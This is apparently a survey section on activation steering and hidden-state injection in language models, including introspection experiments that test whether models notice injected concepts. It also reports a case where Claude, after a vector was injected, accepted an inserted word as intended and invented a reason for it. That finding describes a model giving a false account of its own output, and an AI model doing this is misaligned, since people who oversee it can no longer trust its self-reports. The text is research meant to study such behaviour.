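Researchers find a soft prompt by gradient descent and usually insert it at the input. They can also insert a vector directly into a hidden layer, either taking it from another run or building it from several hidden states. They have used such vectors to supply a missing fact, to get a model to solve problems it would otherwise get wrong, to change the ending of a rhyme, and to test whether a model can report a change in its internal state.

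### Replacing a hidden state or adding to it

Suppose a hidden state has only three entries, which show how strongly the model represents "rabbit", how strongly it represents "mouse", and whether a line of verse has just ended. The state is (4, 0, 3), and a researcher wants the model to write about a mouse instead of a rabbit.

| Operation | New state | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the state with (0, 4, 0), from a text about a mouse | (0, 4, 0) | The rabbit is gone, but so is the end of the line |
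| Add "mouse", (0, 4, 0) | (4, 4, 3) | Both animals are present |
| Add "mouse minus rabbit", (−4, 4, 0) | (0, 4, 3) | Only the animal changes |
| Add "mouse minus rabbit" at double strength | (−4, 8, 3) | The change overshoots |

Replacing a hidden state removes everything the earlier layers had put into it, so replacement is a stricter test of what a vector contains than addition. It also brings in whatever else the new state contains, such as traces of its original context. Adding a vector keeps the old content, so the model is more likely to continue sensibly, but the old content can interfere with the new.

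Both operations leave the other positions unchanged. Later tokens can also still attend to the lower-layer states at the same position, which causes placeholder contamination. A model can therefore sometimes recover information that a replacement was meant to remove.

### Supplying an intermediate answer

Ghandeharioun and colleagues repaired Vicuna 13B's answers to two-step questions by replacing one hidden state with another. One question asked for the chief executive of the company that created Visual Basic Script. They in effect ran its two halves as separate prompts and moved a hidden state from the first into the second, "The current CEO of". That state was the second prompt's only source of information about Visual Basic Script, so a correct answer is evidence that the state identified Microsoft.

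The accuracy figures are less convincing because the intervention could succeed with any of 1,600 pairs of layers. Only 46 of 1,104 candidate questions met the conditions for the test, so the improvement over the plain prompt is from 9 correct answers to 23. The 35.7% for step-by-step prompting doesn't correspond to a whole number out of 46, which suggests it covers fewer questions. The researchers also relied on knowing where each question divides. They present the result as a proof of concept, not a rival to written reasoning.

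Adding a vector can also supply a missing step. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) tested a method called memory injection on larger models. The method takes the difference between the model's representation of an intermediate answer when the text names it and when the text only implies it, then adds that difference to the residual stream. This multiplied the probability of the answer by 6.6 in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and by 5.1 in one with 70 billion. The probability can still be small after such an increase (1% would become 6.6%), and building the vector requires knowing the intermediate answer.

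With a strong injection, the best layer was in the middle of the model. Injecting at the last layer achieved only 34% of the largest possible gain in the smaller model and 66% in the larger one. When the researchers used a decoder similar to the tuned lens to choose the layer, they achieved 61% and 82%.

### Moving states from written reasoning into a direct answer

Language models solve many more arithmetic problems when they write out their reasoning. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, tested whether one hidden state from that reasoning is enough to solve the problem. They ran each of 1,319 school-level word problems twice, asking once for step-by-step reasoning and once for only the final number. They then replaced the hidden state at the last token of the answer-only prompt with the state of one reasoning token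 at the same layer, and let the model continue.

Llama 3.1 8B solved 8.7% of the problems with the direct prompt and 84.6% with written reasoning. At least one replacement led to the right answer for 99.5% of the problems, including nearly all those the model had got wrong with written reasoning. But the researchers made roughly 2,700 attempts per problem, since the reasoning averaged about 170 tokens and they tried about 16 layers. A single replacement succeeded on average 31% of the time in the middle layers and 20% in the early ones.

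Many of the successful states seem to have restarted the model's reasoning instead of supplying an answer. After a replacement, the model often ignored the instruction not to show its steps. It was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote out full reasoning, but only 10.8% when it gave just a number. States from verbs worked 42% of the time, compared with 13% for states from the numbers in a calculation. When the model had enough room to write, using the same early token and layer for every problem gave the right answer 80% of the time. That is close to the accuracy of ordinary written reasoning, and the state from such an early token is unlikely to contain a finished solution.

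In one problem, three cats each eat 60 grams of food twice a day, and the model has to work out how long 720 grams will last. The model originally forgot that there were three cats and answered six days. After the researchers transferred the state of the word "need", the model tried again and correctly answered two days. The state may have held the missing detail, but the model may also have just done better on a new attempt. Sampling the model's reasoning 2,700 times per problem without the transfer would show how often new attempts alone succeed.

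The same researchers tested how exact the transferred vector has to be. They took about 65,000 successful replacements and turned each vector h towards a random direction without changing its norm:

h̃ = |h| × (α ĥ + √(1 − α²) û)

Here ĥ is h scaled to length 1, û is a random vector of length 1 at right angles to it, and α is the cosine similarity between the old vector and the new one.

| Cosine similarity to the original | Angle | Replacements that still worked |
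|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0° | 100% |
| 0.75 | 41° | 82.5% |
| 0.50 | 60° | 67.0% |
| 0.25 | 76° | 33.3% |
| 0.00 | 90° | 20.7% |

The last row means that about a fifth of the successes didn't depend on the vector's direction. Some of these may be problems the model could solve anyway. The other rows show a high tolerance for random error. This is plausible because in a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 1/√4096, or 0.016, with any particular direction that a later layer responds to. Random noise therefore weakens the signal but rarely resembles a different one.

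A much smaller error can ruin a vector if the error isn't random. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) extended the experiment to 25 reasoning tasks. For each question, they averaged the reasoning states that gave the right answer when transferred, and separately averaged those that didn't. They then turned the last state of the direct prompt to point in a chosen direction, keeping its norm.

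| Direction of the last state | Accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy, Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 46% | 52% |
| Average of the successful states | 80% | 82% |
| Successful average minus half the unsuccessful average | 85% | 86% |
| Average of the unsuccessful states | 9% | 16% |
| One direction shared by all questions in a task | 46% | 50% |

Written reasoning scored 69% and 77% on the same tasks. In Llama, the successful and unsuccessful averages are about 27 degrees apart, but the first gives 80% accuracy and the second 9%. The length of the vector mattered much less. Inserting the best direction at lengths from half to four times the usual kept accuracy between 83% and 87%.

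The researchers needed the correct answer to each question to build its direction, so these scores don't mean that the models already knew the answers. On tasks with two possible answers, the direction may do little more than push the model towards the right one. On a true-or-false logic task, Llama scored 100% with the best direction and 7% with the unsuccessful average, far below the 50% expected from guessing. This explanation fits arithmetic word problems less well, because there the model wrote short calculations and its accuracy rose from 9% to 86%. The directions are not yet a practical way to answer new questions, because accuracy didn't improve when the researchers trained a simple model to predict the direction from the direct prompt.

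### Steering by editing a description

One of the two models in a natural language autoencoder turns a description back into a vector, so a researcher can write to a hidden layer in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this to change a rhyme. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The autoencoder's description of the hidden state at the line break mentioned a rabbit, which suggests Opus had planned the rhyme before starting the second line.

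To test this, the researchers:

1. Edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
2. Converted the original and edited descriptions to vectors.
3. Subtracted the original vector from the edited one to get a difference, Δ.
4. Added Δ to the real hidden state at the line break, scaled to a fraction of that state's norm.

Once the added vector was at least half as long as that state, Opus stopped ending the line with "rabbit". The most common endings were "mouse" and "house", in roughly equal numbers. The researchers reported a success rate of about 50%. Some of the completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

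The researchers added the vector only at the line break, several words before the rhyme, so it did more than make a particular next word more likely. It also had to override the rhyme, since neither "mouse" nor "house" rhymes with "grab it". This is good evidence that the state at the line break influences how the line ends, but weaker evidence for the rest of the description, because the researchers changed all the related words together.

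Replacing Opus's hidden state with the vector from the edited description, scaled to the same norm, had no effect. The same replacement consistently made Claude Haiku 3.5 produce "mouse" when the researchers used an autoencoder for the layer where earlier work had located the planning. They suggest that the difficulties with Opus may have arisen because the plan matters most at a different layer, because it is spread over several tokens, or because the autoencoder rebuilds the vector imperfectly.

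Imperfect rebuilding would hurt replacement more than addition. If the rebuilt vectors are h + e for the original description and h* + e* for the edited one, where h and h* are the correct vectors and e and e* are errors, then

Δ = (h* − h) + (e* − e)

The two descriptions are nearly the same, so the errors are probably similar and mostly cancel. Replacement inserts the whole of e*, including any error. But a large error should have disrupted the line in some way, and the behaviour didn't change. It seems more likely that Opus could still get the plan from other tokens or layers, or work out the rhyme again at the end of the line.

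### Visible in one place, changeable in another

The layer and component where a concept is easiest to read can be a poor place to change it. Pettyjohn and colleagues used decoders to measure how strongly toxic words showed up in six kinds of activation in each layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They then subtracted a "toxicity" direction from each kind and measured the effect on the model's text. The rankings by visibility of toxic words and by effect on the text were negatively correlated (−0.43). Toxic words were least visible in the outputs of the multilayer perceptrons, but changing those outputs reduced toxicity the most. Toxic words were highly visible in the perceptrons' inputs, but subtracting the direction there made the text more toxic.

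A change in behaviour shows that the later layers respond to a vector at that place and strength. The vector may still not mean what its label says, because it can work by switching the model to another style of answer, favouring certain words, or disturbing whatever the model would otherwise have done. The more specific the predicted change, the fewer of these explanations fit. Many of them could explain a rise in accuracy, but few could explain a mouse appearing where the researchers inserted "mouse". A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one, since the model may have the same information elsewhere.

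### Asking a model whether it notices

Another way to test an injected vector is to ask the model about it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) called this concept injection. To build a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey took the hidden state for "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average state for other words, much as Pepper and colleagues built their topic vectors. In a separate prompt, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, then asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. Lindsey added the vector throughout the last part of this prompt and the model's reply.

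A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before naming the concept. A model that named the concept first could have written "bread" because of the vector, then inferred the injection from its own output.

Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best in the study, with Opus 4.1 succeeding in about 20% of trials. None of the publicly released Claude models reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one, though a model with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would still produce that result about 5% of the time. Injection worked best about two-thirds of the way through the model. When the vector was injected at later layers, the model sometimes mentioned the concept without reporting an injected thought.

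Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best, and much stronger injections made the answers incoherent. Abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" were the easiest to detect.

Lindsey tested several simpler explanations:

- **The vector makes the model say yes.** Injecting the same vectors during unrelated questions that the model normally answered "no" didn't produce more "yes" answers.
- **The model claims to detect a thought because it wants an excuse to mention the concept.** When the prompt also let the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing, it still reported the injection in 18% of 50 trials.
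- **Any disturbance will do.** Random vectors had no effect until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then the model noticed only 9 of 100.

However, the negative of a concept vector, which has no obvious meaning, was about as effective at strength 4 as the concept vector itself. The words the model then named had no clear pattern, and Lindsey suspects that the model made them up. A model may therefore notice that something is unusual without being able to identify it.

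Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on large open models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* and reached a similar conclusion. The models could detect an injection even when they couldn't reliably identify the concept, and they often named a wrong one. Detection and identification therefore seem to use different mechanisms. Lindsey had considered identification less surprising than detection, because a concept vector tends to make a model talk about that concept anyway.

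Lederman and Mahowald also examined a rival explanation called probability matching. A vector for "bread" makes the model assign a higher probability to text about bread and a lower one to an ordinary prompt about something else. The model might report that something is wrong because the prompt is improbable, without detecting anything about its own hidden states.

Another objection is that an injection might directly cause a correct report, without the model first registering the state it describes. Macar, Yang and colleagues (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, 2026) mention an argument that detection is the strongest existing test of this objection, because a vector for "bread" has no direct connection to the idea of an injection. But Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments don't directly show that the model internally represents its own state. The mechanism could be as simple as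 a check for unusual activity along certain directions.

Macar and colleagues also found moderate detection rates and no false alarms in open models, across a range of prompts. The ability was strongest when the model answered as its usual assistant character. They found that it was absent in models trained only to predict text, and appeared when those models were later trained on preferred and rejected answers. Similarly, Lindsey found that Claude models without this later training often reported thoughts that nobody had injected.

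In most of these trials the vector is still active while the model answers, so it can influence the answer directly. *Latent Introspection* (2026) avoids this by shifting the hidden states of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while the model processes earlier text, and turning the injection off before it generates anything. Any sign of the concept in the answer then has to come from the stored states.

Lindsey also used stored states to test how a model decides whether it meant to say something. Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into Claude's reply, then asked Claude whether the word was intentional. Claude normally said it was an accident. When Lindsey injected the vector for "bread" into the hidden states before that word, Claude more often accepted the word as intended and invented a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the word had no similar effect, so Claude's answer depended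 partly on its earlier states. Injection worked best at a layer just over halfway through the model, and had no effect at the layer that was best for detecting injected thoughts.

Training can make detection far more reliable. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues report that Rivera and Africa (2026) fine-tuned models to recognize injections and reached up to 95.5% detection with no false alarms. When the concept wasn't in the training data, the models named it correctly 71.2% of the time. Macar and colleagues take this as a sign that ordinary prompts bring out only part of what models can detect. But fine-tuning can also create an ability, so the result shows that information about the injection is available to the later layers, not that the original models were already using it.
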